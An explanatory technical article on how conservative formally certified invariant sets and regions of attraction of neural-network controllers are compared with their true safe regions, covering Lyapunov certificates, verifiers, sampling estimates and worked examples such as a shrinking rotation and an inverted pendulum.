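# How conservative certified invariant sets of learned controllers are compared with their true safe regions

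## What are a certified invariant set and a true safe region?

A feedback controller measures the state of a machine many times a second and responds to each measurement with an input, such as a motor torque or a steering angle. A neural network can do this job. Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025), in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, trace control engineers' interest in such networks back to the late 1980s. The networks are appealing partly because they can represent very complicated control laws and, once trained, still run fast on modest embedded hardware.

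Training does not show from which starting states the network works. In simulation it may balance a pendulum from almost every starting angle, while a mathematical proof covers only a small region in the middle. A proof that leaves out safe states is *conservative*. Measuring how conservative it is requires exact definitions of the proved region and the true safe region.

### The closed loop and its invariant sets

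The system under control is the *plant*. In discrete time its state x, a list of numbers such as a pendulum's angle and angular speed, moves in steps:

x⁺ = f(x, u),

where u is the input and x⁺ is the state one step later. A controller is a function π that picks the input from the state, u = π(x). It is a *learned controller* if training, rather than an engineer's derivation, has fixed that function. Its *Lipschitz constant* is its maximum steepness, the largest factor by which it can magnify a difference between two states. Plant and controller running together form the *closed loop*,

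x⁺ = f(x, π(x)) = g(x),

in which the next state depends only on the present one (and on disturbances, where a study includes them). In continuous time the law becomes ẋ = f(x, π(x)), and derivatives take over the role that differences between steps play here.

A *safety constraint* is a set X of permitted states. A system in X now may still leave it later. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car that must keep its distance from the car ahead. If the car is going too fast, the distance may still be positive, so the constraint holds, but the brakes are too weak to prevent a collision some steps later.

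Lasting safety therefore needs a set of states that the closed loop never leaves. A set S is an *invariant set* within the constraint if

S ⊆ X, and g(x) ∈ S for every x in S.

Every step from a state in S ends in S, so a state that starts in S never leaves. Most reachability tools don't provide this guarantee. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023) point out in *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems* that methods for bounding the states a neural-network-controlled system can reach in finite time do not readily extend to infinite time.

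Any union of invariant sets is invariant, so the union of them all is the largest invariant set. Wang and Axehill (2026), in *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions*, characterise this set for linear systems with disturbances and uncertain coefficients, and note that it may be empty. *The Maximal Positively Invariant Set* (2017) uses the same definition for polynomial dynamics. In studies of safety, this largest set is the controller's *true region*.

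Many studies are about convergence instead. Their true region is the *region of attraction*, the set of all starting states from which the closed loop converges to a target state, by convention the origin.

Neither invariance nor convergence implies the other. Under a map that rotates the plane by 45 degrees about the origin, every disc centered at the origin is invariant, but no state except the origin converges there. If the map also shrinks the plane by a factor of 0.9 at each step, every state converges to the origin. But if the safety constraint is the square |x₁| ≤ 1, |x₂| ≤ 1, a state that starts at the corner (1, 1) moves to (0, 1.27) after one step, which is outside the square. The square is therefore not invariant, even though every state in it converges to the origin.

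### Certificates

A simulation follows one starting state at a time, and there are infinitely many. A *certificate* is a function or set whose properties, once someone has checked them, prove invariance or convergence for a whole region. The classical one is the *Lyapunov function*, a function V of the state with

V(0) = 0,
V(x) > 0 for every other x,
V(g(x)) − V(x) < 0 for every x other than 0.

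In continuous time, the last line becomes ∇V(x)·f(x, π(x)) < 0. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, suggest thinking of V as a generalised energy, since a system that always loses energy must come to rest.

Such a function usually certifies a *sublevel set*, the set of all states where V is at or below a chosen value ρ. If V decreases everywhere in this set, then any state x in it has a successor with V(g(x)) < V(x) ≤ ρ, which is also in the set, so the set is invariant. If V is also continuous and the set is closed and bounded, V falls to zero along every trajectory in the set, so every trajectory converges. These trajectories are also safe if the set lies within X. A *barrier function* proves only invariance. In discrete time, it needs only to satisfy the condition that h(x) ≤ 0 always implies h(g(x)) ≤ 0, which keeps the state in the set but doesn't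 require it to converge.

A small counterexample from Detailleur and colleagues shows that all the conditions matter. The closed loop x⁺ = 2x is unstable, since every step doubles the distance from the origin. Yet V(x) = (x − 2)²(x + 2)²/5 decreases along its trajectories for |x| ≤ 1/2, because V has a peak of height 3.2 at the origin and falls as the state moves away. Decrease proves stability only when V has its minimum at the target and the sublevel set lies inside the region where the decrease holds.

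The second of these requirements needs care, because software typically checks the decrease on a box, and a box is seldom invariant. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) first proves the decrease throughout a box. It then takes a larger box that contains every state reachable from the first in one step, and computes the minimum c of V over the frame between the two boxes. The certified region is the set of states in the inner box with V below c. No state in this region can jump into the frame, because V is at least c in the frame and V only falls. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker condition. For each state in the box, either V(x) ≥ ρ, or V falls by a fixed fraction and the next state stays in the box. The verifier therefore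 does not have to prove a decrease in corners of the box that the certified region excludes anyway.

### Verifiers

A Lyapunov condition has to hold at every state in a region, and checking a finite sample of states cannot prove that it does. A *verifier* is software that proves the condition for all of them. This task is computationally hard. Detailleur and colleagues recall that deciding whether a closed loop is asymptotically stable is NP-hard in general, even if the network has a single neuron. Most of the literature uses one of four kinds of verifier.

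*Mixed-integer programming* suits networks built from ReLU neurons, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The program gives each neuron that could be either on or off a 0-or-1 variable and computes an upper bound on V(g(x)) − V(x) over a cell of states. If the bound is negative, V decreases throughout the cell.

*SMT solvers* decide whether any real numbers satisfy a logical formula, so engineers use them to search for a state that violates the condition. The solver dReal accepts nonlinear functions such as sines and exponentials, but it decides formulas only to within a tolerance δ. Under the theory in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012), it either proves that no violation exists or reports that a version of the formula loosened by δ has a solution. The second result can be a false alarm. According to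 *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014), dReal also produces a logical proof of its answer, which a separate theorem prover can check.

The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN uses *bound propagation with branch and bound*. It computes a linear function that lies below the quantity of interest everywhere on a box. If the minimum of that function on the box is positive, the box is verified. Otherwise, the verifier splits the box and repeats the computation on each piece. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once.

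*Semidefinite and sum-of-squares programs* search for a way to write the quantity as a sum of squared polynomials, which cannot be negative. This search is a convex optimisation problem over matrices. The polynomial conditions y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0 exactly encode a ReLU neuron with input z and output y.

A success with any of these tools is a proof, but a failure may mean either that the condition is false or that the tool was too coarse or ran out of time. The proof often excludes a small neighbourhood of the origin, as in Ledesma Martin and Pauli, because the change in V tends to zero there and numerical solvers struggle to prove it strictly negative. Under suitable extra conditions, the result still gives practical stability, but it does not establish convergence to the origin itself.

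### Three nested regions and two gaps

The *certified region* is the set of states for which a formal proof of safety exists. It lies inside the true region because a correct proof cannot cover an unsafe state.

Outside the true region there is a larger set, which does not depend on the learned controller at all. Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, call a set S controlled invariant if for every x in S *there exists* an admissible input u with f(x, u) ∈ S. The *maximal controlled invariant set* is the largest such set. An ordinary invariant set demands more, since the input that keeps the state inside must be the very one that the controller chooses, u = π(x). So every invariant set of a controller with admissible inputs is also controlled invariant, and this gives the nesting

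certified region ⊆ true region ⊆ maximal controlled invariant set.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe that the second inclusion holds by definition. (When a study concerns convergence, the outermost set becomes the set of states that some admissible controller can bring to the target.)

Each inclusion leaves a gap. The *proof gap*, between the certified and the true region, contains states that are safe under the learned controller but have not been proved safe. A better certificate or a sharper verifier can shrink this gap without changing the network's weights. The *controller gap*, between the true region and the maximal controlled invariant set, contains states that fail under this controller but that another controller would keep safe. Only changing the controller can shrink this gap. The 2024 tutorial by Yang and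 colleagues describes how the controller gap typically closes during reinforcement learning, that is, training by trial and reward. A randomly initialised controller has a small safe region, which grows with training towards that of the optimal controller. In their emergency-braking task, a controller trained for 50 steps violated the constraint from a starting state that was safe under a controller trained for 10,000 steps.

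The *volume ratio* measures the proof gap:

volume ratio = volume of the certified region ÷ volume of the true region of the same controller.

A value of 1 means that the proof certifies the entire true region. A controller can have a ratio of 1 and still be poor, because its true region may be tiny. For most neural networks, nobody knows the true region exactly, so the denominator is a *sampled region*, which is estimated by simulating many starting states and has its own errors.

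The proof gap appears even for very small controllers. *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network* (2026) treats the classical three-gain PID controller as a network with three weights and certifies it with a quadratic Lyapunov function. For one controller, the certified set contained 88.4 per cent of starting states drawn from a Gaussian distribution, while only 0.52 per cent of the starts diverged in simulation. About 11 per cent of the starts therefore lay outside the certified set but did not diverge. For another controller the gap almost vanished, with 99.99 per cent certified and no divergence. These shares are not volume ratios, because the Gaussian gives central states more weight than outlying ones. They probably understate the gap, since the proof tends to miss outlying states. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) reports a similar finding for a neural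 controller that holds an iron ball at a set height. dReal confirmed the Lyapunov conditions, and the region of attraction was larger than the one the theory guaranteed.

Other comparisons mix the two gaps. *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller* (2025) studies a two-wheeled inverted pendulum. Its neural controller replaces a predictive controller, which solves an optimisation problem at every step and is too slow for the on-board computer. The network's certified region was smaller than the set of states from which the predictive controller's optimisation problem has a solution. The network may be able to handle some of the missing states, though this is unproven, and may be unable to handle others. The comparison does not separate the two kinds, so it does not give the ratio of the certified region's volume to that of the network's true safe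 region.

### A worked example: rotate and shrink

The shrinking rotation from above is simple enough to compute every region exactly. The closed loop is x⁺ = Ax with

A = 0.9 × (rotation by 45 degrees),

so that the point (x₁, x₂) moves to 0.636 × (x₁ − x₂, x₁ + x₂), where 0.636 is 0.9/√2. The safety constraint X is the square |x₁| ≤ 1, |x₂| ≤ 1, of area 4.

The true safe region is the largest invariant set, which Wang and Axehill compute by repeated trimming. They start with X₀ = X and define Xₖ₊₁ as the set of states in X whose successor lies in Xₖ. Then Xₖ contains exactly the states that respect the constraint for k steps. If one round removes nothing, no later round will either, and the current set is the largest invariant set.

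For this system, the process must end. *On Complexity Bounds for the Maximal Admissible Set of Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (Ossareh and Kolmanovsky, 2023) covers stable linear systems with constraints of this kind, for which finitely many inequalities always suffice, and bounds the number of steps to examine. In this example, four steps turn the plane by 180 degrees and shrink it by a factor of 0.9⁴ = 0.656, so A⁴x = −0.656x. A state that satisfies the constraint now will therefore satisfy it again four steps later, so only steps 0 to 3 need to be checked.

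*Step 0* gives the square itself.

*Step 1* requires that Ax lie in the square, which means

|x₁ − x₂| ≤ √2/0.9 ≈ 1.571 and |x₁ + x₂| ≤ 1.571.

At each corner of the square, one of these quantities equals 2, so the new inequalities cut off all four corners and leave an octagon.

*Step 2* requires that A²x lie in the square. Applying A twice rotates the plane by 90 degrees and scales it by 0.81, so the condition becomes |x₁| ≤ 1/0.81 ≈ 1.235 and the same for x₂. Every point in the square already satisfies both bounds, so this step removes nothing and the octagon is the largest invariant set.

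Each lost corner is a right triangle with legs of length 2 − 1.571 = 0.429 and an area of 0.429²/2 ≈ 0.092. The octagon's area is therefore 4 − 4 × 0.092 ≈ 3.63. As a check, its vertex (1, 0.571) moves to (0.273, 1), which lies on the upper edge.

**The certified region.** Suppose now that the certificate must be a quadratic Lyapunov function, V(x) = xᵀPx with a positive definite matrix P. Its sublevel sets are ellipses around the origin. The simplest choice is V(x) = x₁² + x₂². Rotation preserves length and the shrinking multiplies it by 0.9, so

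V(Ax) = 0.81 V(x),

and V falls by 19 per cent at every step. All discs around the origin are invariant, and the largest one that fits in the square has radius 1 and area π ≈ 3.14.

No other ellipse does better. Write the ellipse as the set of x with xᵀW⁻¹x ≤ 1, where W is a symmetric, positive definite matrix. It extends to √W₁₁ along the first axis and √W₂₂ along the second, so it fits in the square only if W₁₁ ≤ 1 and W₂₂ ≤ 1. Its area is

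π √(W₁₁W₂₂ − W₁₂²) ≤ π,

with equality only when W is the identity matrix, which is the unit disc.

**The volume ratio** is 3.142/3.633 ≈ 0.865, so about 13.5 per cent of the safe area is uncertified. Every step, including verification, was exact, so the whole loss comes from using an ellipse. For example, the state (1, 0.5) satisfies every inequality of the octagon, so the closed loop keeps it safe forever, but it is 1.12 from the origin and therefore lies outside the disc.

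The corner (1, 1) is different because the controller actually fails there. Suppose the plant's inputs were strong enough for some other controller to send every state of the square straight to the origin. The maximal controlled invariant set would then be the whole square, and the octagon would fill 3.633/4 ≈ 0.908 of it. Anyone who compared the disc directly with the square would get π/4 ≈ 0.785, the product of 0.865 and 0.908, and would wrongly attribute the controller's failure at the corners to the proof.

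## How is the true safe region estimated by sampling?

Few plants with neural-network controllers allow an exact calculation like the one for the shrinking rotation, so engineers sample the true region instead. Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016), in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation*, set out the method for the region of attraction. In its simplest form it has five steps:

1. Choose a domain D, usually a box of starting states.
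2. Draw N starting states from D, independently and uniformly.
3. Simulate the closed loop from each of them up to a fixed time, the *horizon*.
4. Classify each run as a success or a failure.
5. Divide the number of successes M by N and multiply by the volume of D.

The result, (M/N) × vol(D), estimates the volume of the region.

Fici, Wahby and colleagues (2026), in *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator*, used sampling to estimate this region for a small two-wheeled balancing robot under conventional controllers. They simulated 5,000 starts from a box of speeds up to 1 m/s, tilts up to 1.5 rad and tilt rates up to 1.5 rad/s, in both directions. Each simulation ran for 20 seconds in steps of 0.01 seconds, and 58.48 per cent succeeded. The box has a volume of 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 in these units, so the region fills about 10.5 of it. They fixed the robot's fourth state variable,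 its position, at zero, so this is the volume of a three-dimensional slice.

### Deciding whether a run succeeded

Convergence is defined over infinite time, so a finite run cannot establish it by itself. Researchers usually use a *tolerance ball* instead, counting a run as successful if it ends within a small distance of the target. In *Hybrid Systems Neural Control with Region-of-Attraction Planner*, Meng and Fan (2023) used a radius of 0.01 and between 1,000 and 10,000 starting points to choose the sublevel set they use in place of the region of attraction.

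A trajectory can enter such a ball and leave it again. Fici and colleagues therefore replaced the ball with a certified invariant set. They split the closed loop into a linear part and a nonlinear remainder, and found a radius within which the remainder is too small to stop a quadratic Lyapunov function from decreasing. They then took the function's largest sublevel set inside that radius. Any trajectory that enters this set must converge, so only numerical error in the simulation could make a successful run misleading.

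In a safety test, a run succeeds if it violates no constraint before the horizon. This is the right test because the largest invariant set consists of exactly those states whose entire trajectory respects the constraints. *Deciphering the imprint of topology on nonlinear dynamical network stability* (2016) uses the same kind of simulation to test both whether trajectories return to the target and whether they stay inside a desirable region.

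A finite simulation horizon biases convergence tests and safety tests in opposite directions. A convergence test checks whether a run reaches a target set. If that set is certified invariant, every success is genuine, but a run too slow to reach it before the simulation ends counts as a failure, so the estimated region tends to be too small. In a safety test, every violation is genuine, but a run that would violate the constraint after the simulation ends counts as a success. This tends to make the estimated region too large, so a certificate looks more conservative than it is.

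### The sampling error and the 3/n rule

If the region fills a share p of the domain, each run succeeds with probability p, like the toss of a biased coin. The estimate M/N then has the standard error

√(p(1 − p)/N).

The octagon from the shrinking rotation fills 0.908 of its square. With 10,000 random starts, the estimate of this fraction has a standard error of 0.0029, so the estimated area would typically be within about 0.012 of the true 3.633. For the balancing robot, the same formula gives a standard error of 0.7 percentage points.

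The formula doesn't include the dimension of the state because, as Schultz and colleagues point out, the method estimates only a volume and not a shape. A high-dimensional system needs no more runs than a low-dimensional one for the same absolute error, but according to *Bounding the first exit from the basin* (2017), the time per run grows at least linearly with the dimension.

In the same runs, the fraction of the M successful starts that lie in the certified region estimates the volume ratio. If the true ratio is r, the standard error is √(r(1 − r)/M). For the disc inside the octagon, with r = 0.865 and about 9,080 successes, the standard error is 0.0036.

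When every run succeeds, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is too optimistic. *Deciphering the imprint of topology on nonlinear dynamical network stability* handles this case with the Agresti–Coull correction, which adds a few fictitious successes and failures. The *3/n rule* is simpler. If the failure probability is q, then n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, which for small q means q ≈ 3/n. So if n runs produce no failures, the failure probability is at most about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that observing no events does not show that a treatment is harmless.

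A million runs without a failure give an upper bound of 3 in a million on the probability of failure. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) reached about this bound for a quadrotor with twelve state variables in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, although a targeted search could still find violations of the Lyapunov condition.

Some runs may fail without making a bound impossible. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, describe the general version. With k failures in N runs, the failure probability is at most ε with confidence 1 − β, provided that

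Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β.

The left side is the probability of k or fewer failures if the failure probability were exactly ε. Setting k = 0 and β = 0.05 gives the 3/n rule again. For a simulated racing car, Wang and colleagues chose a million starting states, ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻¹⁰. At these settings, more than 9,300 runs could fail and the bound would still hold. Each run lasted two seconds, so the bound doesn't cover later failures.

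### What a large sample can still miss

Random sampling can bound the probability of failure, but this only bounds the volume of the failure region, and in many dimensions a region with little volume can still be wide. In a twelve-dimensional box, a cube with sides 34 per cent as long as the box's fills only 2.4 millionths of it. A million random starts would miss this cube about 9 per cent of the time. In two dimensions, a square filling the same fraction of the box would have sides only 0.15 per cent as long as the box's. Failure regions can also be thin sheets, which are long in most directions but have almost no volume. Random sampling finds these late or never, while a search that follows the gradient towards worse behaviour may find them quickly.

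The closer a trajectory starts to the edge of the true safe region, the longer it must be simulated to tell whether it escapes. If the distance from the edge grows by a factor of e each second, a state that starts 0.001 from the edge needs about 7 seconds to get a distance of 1 away. After a two-second simulation, it is only about 0.0074 away. Plotting the success fraction against the simulation horizon helps check whether the horizon is long enough. In *Bounding the first exit from the basin*, these curves approach the long-run estimate of 0.9874 only beyond a certain time scale. A flat curve is good evidence that the horizon is long enough, but it can't rule out escapes that take longer than the longest run.

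**Simulation step size.** A simulator replaces a continuous-time plant with a discrete-time one, whose true region may differ. Take ẋ = −x³, for which every starting state converges to zero. The simplest integration rule, Euler's, with step h gives

x⁺ = x − hx³ = x(1 − hx²),

which converges only if |x| < √(2/h). With h = 0.01, every start beyond 14.1 diverges in the simulation, although none would in reality. A coarse step can also jump over a brief constraint violation.

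Near a region's edge, small rounding errors can push a trajectory to the wrong side. If the edge is smooth, the share of starting points at risk is proportional to the error ε. If it is fractal, the share is proportional to ε^α with α below 1, so better precision helps much less. With α = 0.1, halving the share requires an error about a thousand times smaller. Schultz and colleagues tested this on a driven pendulum with a fractal edge. Changing the numerical precision changed the outcome of some runs, but the errors largely cancelled, and the success fractions over 1,000 runs mostly stayed within one standard error. The errors did not cancel for a map in which the regions of several attractors interpenetrate everywhere, and the estimates varied by up to 50 per cent.

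Schultz and colleagues recommend repeating the estimate at a lower precision. If the difference is smaller than the standard error, rounding does not matter. Step size can be tested the same way, by halving the step and checking whether the fraction changes.

When p is small, successes are rare and the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(Np). Li and colleagues trained a controller for a cart that balances a pole, and the region they found filled less than 1 per cent of the training domain. At p = 0.01, a thousand runs produce about ten successes and a relative error of 32 per cent. Reducing the error to 5 per cent takes 40,000 runs, or 400 million if p = 10⁻⁶. Sampling from a smaller box reduces the number of runs needed, as long as the box still contains the region. For training, Li and colleagues avoided the problem by using a gradient search to place points inside the region. This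 is a good way to find training data, but the points are not uniformly distributed, so their success rate does not estimate the region's volume.

### Grids

A regular grid spaces the starting states evenly, so it maps the region's shape without the large gaps that random draws might leave. However, a grid estimate has no simple standard error, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 100 points per axis, a grid needs 10,000 runs in two dimensions and a trillion in six.

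A grid or random sample of states can support a proof about a whole region only with a bound on how much the quantity being checked can change between points. Wang and colleagues describe a method that checks a barrier condition at sampled states and uses a Lipschitz constant to supply this bound, which extends each check to a ball around the state. If every check passes and the balls cover the region, the condition holds throughout it.

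### Hamilton–Jacobi computation

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* assigns each state a safety margin. Let l(x) be the distance from x to the edge of the constraint set, counted as negative outside it. The value of a state is the smallest l along its trajectory:

V(x) = min over t ≥ 0 of l(x(t)).

The true safe region is the set of states where V(x) ≥ 0. A solver stores V on a grid of states and updates it over longer and longer horizons until it stops changing. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that the computed set approaches the infinite-time answer only as the horizon grows.

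In most studies, though, the solver also maximises V over all admissible inputs, which gives the maximal controlled invariant set. Finding the true safe region of one learned controller requires the same computation with the input fixed at u = π(x). Wang and colleagues use the maximal set as the ground truth for a car with five state variables. They count *false-safe* states, which a candidate certificate wrongly accepts, separately from *false-unsafe* states, which it wrongly rejects. The false-unsafe rate therefore measures conservatism relative to the best possible controller.

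Their grid has 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 nodes, about 159 million. Since the number of nodes grows exponentially with the number of state variables, they put the practical limit at about six.

The computed value converges to the exact one as the grid spacing goes to zero. At any finite spacing, the computed edge of the safe region may be slightly too far in or out, and *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) stresses that existing grid methods for continuous-time systems guarantee neither an inner nor an outer approximation. The error can be small in practice. *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints* (2014) compares a grid solution with an exact one and finds a mean error of about a tenth of the grid spacing and a maximum of about half the spacing. A random-sampling variant, *HJ-Gauss*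 (2026), has an explicit error bound E. Under its regularity conditions and with a stated probability, it correctly classifies every state whose computed value is more than E from zero.

### Zubov's equation

For convergence, a theorem by Zubov describes the region of attraction exactly. Li and colleagues state it for a continuous-time closed loop ẋ = f(x). Suppose that a set A contains the origin, and that a smooth function W on A satisfies

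W(0) = 0, and 0 < W(x) < 1 for every other x in A,
W(x) → 1 as x approaches the edge of A or infinity,
∇W(x)·f(x) = −Ψ(x)(1 − W(x)),

where Ψ is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere. Then A is the whole region of attraction. An ordinary Lyapunov function guarantees only that its sublevel set lies inside the region. The extra requirement, that W reach 1 exactly at the edge, removes the gap.

A one-dimensional example shows how this works. For ẋ = −x + x³, try W(x) = x². Its derivative along trajectories is

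2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²),

which is Zubov's equation with Ψ(x) = 2x². W reaches 1 at x = ±1, so the region of attraction is the interval from −1 to 1. Starts beyond it indeed run away, because there x³ outweighs x.

Such neat solutions are rare. A general one is W(x) = tanh(a ∫‖x(t)‖ᵖ dt) for positive constants a and p, where the integral runs over the whole future trajectory. Evaluating it directly requires a long simulation for every state. Li and colleagues avoid this by simulating for a short time and using the network's value at the end point in place of the rest of the integral. A trained network satisfies the equation only approximately, so its estimate of the edge carries no guarantee until a verifier has checked the Lyapunov conditions on one of the network's sublevel sets.

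### Probabilistic region estimates

Hamilton–Jacobi and Zubov methods need a model of the plant. The method in *Probabilistic Region-of-Attraction Estimation with Scenario Optimization and Converse Theorems* (Cunis, 2023) needs mainly simulated trajectories and gives a statistical bound that does not depend on the dimension. It covers discrete-time systems with a linear part and a Lipschitz-continuous nonlinear part, including linear plants with neural-network controllers.

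The estimate starts with a test that can prove convergence from a finite simulation. Let r be a radius such that every trajectory that starts within distance r of the origin converges. The test simulates p steps from a state x₀ and adds up the squared distances from the origin, ‖x₀‖² + … + ‖xₚ‖². If the sum is below (p + 1)r², at least one state must be closer to the origin than r, so the trajectory converges. Every state in the region of attraction passes the test for some p, but for a fixed p some states in the region may fail it.

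Cunis then fits a polynomial to these sums and lowers its level until none of N₂ fresh starts that failed the test lies inside the sublevel set. The bound ε holds with confidence 1 − δ if

εN₂ ≥ 1.58 × ln(1/δ).

For N₂ = 3,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶, ε is 0.73 per cent. In an example with a predictive controller, the estimate wrongly included 0.02 to 0.04 per cent of test points on average. The share it wrongly left out fell from 11.85 to 1.60 per cent as the polynomial's degree rose from 2 to 8.

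The bound limits the share of failing starts that the estimate includes, but the share of the estimate that fails can be much larger. If the safe region fills 1 per cent of the domain, a bound of 0.73 per cent still allows the estimate to include failing starts that together are nearly three quarters as large as the safe region. The guarantee is therefore weak in high-dimensional problems where the safe region is a tiny part of the domain.

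### Why volume misleads in high dimension

Suppose that a certified region has the same shape as the true region but is only 90 per cent as wide in every direction. In n dimensions its volume ratio is 0.9ⁿ:

| Dimension | Volume ratio at 90 per cent width | Relative width at a volume ratio of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

A volume ratio of 0.28 would suggest a very conservative certified set for a pendulum, but for a quadrotor with twelve state variables it may mean that the set is only a tenth narrower than the true safe region in each direction. Similarly, the 150,000-fold increase in volume that Li and colleagues report for a six-dimensional quadrotor amounts to a factor of only about 7.3 in width.

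The nth root of the volume ratio lets us compare systems of different dimension, but it's only an average. A volume ratio of 0.28 in twelve dimensions could also come from a certified region that is as wide as the true one in eleven directions and 28 per cent as wide in the last. If that direction is the tilt angle, the certificate may be useless. A second measure helps, such as the shortest distance from the target to the edge of each region, which Fici and colleagues mention as an alternative to counting stable starts.

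High dimension also worsens the sampling errors near the edge. In twelve dimensions, 72 per cent of the region's volume lies in the outermost tenth of its radius, so most of the successful starts lie where late escapes and numerical errors distort the estimate most.

### What a fair comparison must report

The certified and sampled regions must belong to the same controller and share a domain, so retraining the network means sampling again. Without constraints, the shrinking rotation's region of attraction is the entire plane, so a certificate for the unit disc has a volume ratio of 0.785 if the domain is the square from −1 to 1, but 0.196 if the square runs from −2 to 2. If the true region extends beyond the domain, the cutoff reduces the denominator and makes the certificate look less conservative. A study should therefore report whether successful starts reach the edge of the domain.

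A study should report the number of runs and the number of successes, because together they determine the standard error. It should also state the horizon, the step size and the tolerance (or the certified target set, if it used one). It should report how much the volume ratio changes when the horizon is doubled and the step size is halved. It should separately count runs that neither reached the target nor clearly failed. Treating all of these runs as failures, then all as successes, gives lower and upper estimates of the true region's volume, and so a range for the volume ratio.

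## What makes a certified set smaller than the true region?

Simulation can show that a proof misses two thirds of the safe states, but not why it misses them. There are five main causes:

1. The verifier checks the Lyapunov condition only inside a chosen box of states, and the certified region cannot extend beyond that box.
2. The certificate comes from a limited family of functions, whose sublevel sets may not fit the shape of the true region.
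3. The Lyapunov function has to decrease at every step, although a trajectory can converge without this.
4. The verifier overestimates how far the next state can stray.
5. The proof leaves out a small neighbourhood of the target.

Few experiments change only one of these causes. Many studies train the controller together with its certificate, so changing the kind of certificate also changes the controller and its true region. The cleanest evidence comes from experiments that keep the networks fixed and from examples small enough to solve by hand.

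### The box

A certified sublevel set must fit inside the box on which the controller was verified, so a larger box leaves room for a larger set. Ledesma Martin and Pauli trained controllers for an inverted pendulum and verified them on a box in which the angle and the angular speed each run from −12 to 12. Without retraining, they then verified the decrease of the Lyapunov function on successive rings around this box, until verification failed on a ring or the box reached a half-width of 30. For one type of certificate, this extension raised the mean certified area over five training runs from about 132 to 821.

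The networks had not changed, so their true regions already contained the extra area. The first certificates therefore had a volume ratio of at most about 132/821 = 0.16. The figure of 821 also depends partly on where the search stopped. The final half-widths had a mean of 28.2 and a standard deviation of 4.0, which is possible only if four of the five runs reached the limit of 30. The true regions may be much larger, since the motor's maximum torque is about eight times the greatest torque that gravity exerts on this pendulum.

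The effect of the box is even clearer in the runs with a quadratic certificate. All five gave exactly the same certified area in the original box, 60.451, although each produced a different controller. Training did not change the quadratic function, so once the whole box had passed the check, the area depended only on the box and the function.

For the second plant, a vehicle that follows a circular path, the proof failed before the search reached its limit. The search started at a half-width of 3 and could have reached 9, but the mean final half-width was between 3.2 and 6.4, depending on the certificate.

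The usual rule that the whole sublevel set must fit inside the box also makes the certified set smaller. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, give an example in which this loss is unnecessary. The closed loop is x⁺ = 0.9x in the plane, the box is the square from −1 to 1 in each coordinate, and V(x) = x₁² + x₂². Every state moves straight towards the origin, so the whole square is invariant, but the rule certifies only the unit disc, which covers 79 per cent of the square. Yang and colleagues instead keep the part of a larger sublevel set that lies in the box, provided that no state in this part leaves the box at the next step. In the example, this certifies the whole square.

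The same change raises the volume ratio for the shrinking rotation, which was 0.865 with the unit disc. The new set is the part of a disc of radius R that lies inside the square. One step brings each of its states to within 0.9R of the origin, so none can leave the square if R ≤ 1/0.9 ≈ 1.111. At the largest such R, the set has an area of 3.589, against 3.633 for the true region, which gives a volume ratio of 0.988. The controller and the Lyapunov function are unchanged, and the check is still exact.

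*Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (Wu, Kantaros and colleagues, 2023) also uses the older rule. Yang and colleagues applied their own condition to pendulum and path-tracking models trained with that study's code, and certified larger regions for the same networks. For a quadrotor with six state variables, the older approach failed because it requires a decrease throughout the box, and a gradient search always found violations during training.

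### The shape of the certificate

The sublevel sets of a quadratic or convex Lyapunov function are convex (ellipses in the quadratic case), so they cannot fill a nonconvex true region. A general neural network can represent almost any shape, but this flexibility makes it harder to train and verify.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli compared six types of certificate. One was a fixed quadratic function. Two used an ordinary ReLU network, either alone or with a small multiple of |x₁| + |x₂| added to keep V positive. Two used a network that is convex by construction, plus either the same term or a small multiple of x₁² + x₂². The sixth was a *Polyak–Łojasiewicz network*, or PLNet,

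V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖²,

where G is a network that magnifies every distance by a factor between 0.5 and 2. The edge of a sublevel set can therefore be at most four times as far from the origin in one direction as in another, but the set need not be convex.

Each type had five runs with different random seeds and a time limit of 15 minutes per run. The mean certified areas were:

| Certificate | Pendulum, original box | Pendulum, with rings | Path tracking, original box | Path tracking, with rings |
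|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLNet | 132.3 | 820.7 | 13.6 | 24.2 |
| Quadratic | 60.5 | 323.8 | 12.1 | 55.8 |
| Convex network, absolute-value term | 50.4 | 256.0 | 8.7 | 13.0 |
| Ordinary network | 40.1 | 193.9 | 9.8 | 16.0 |
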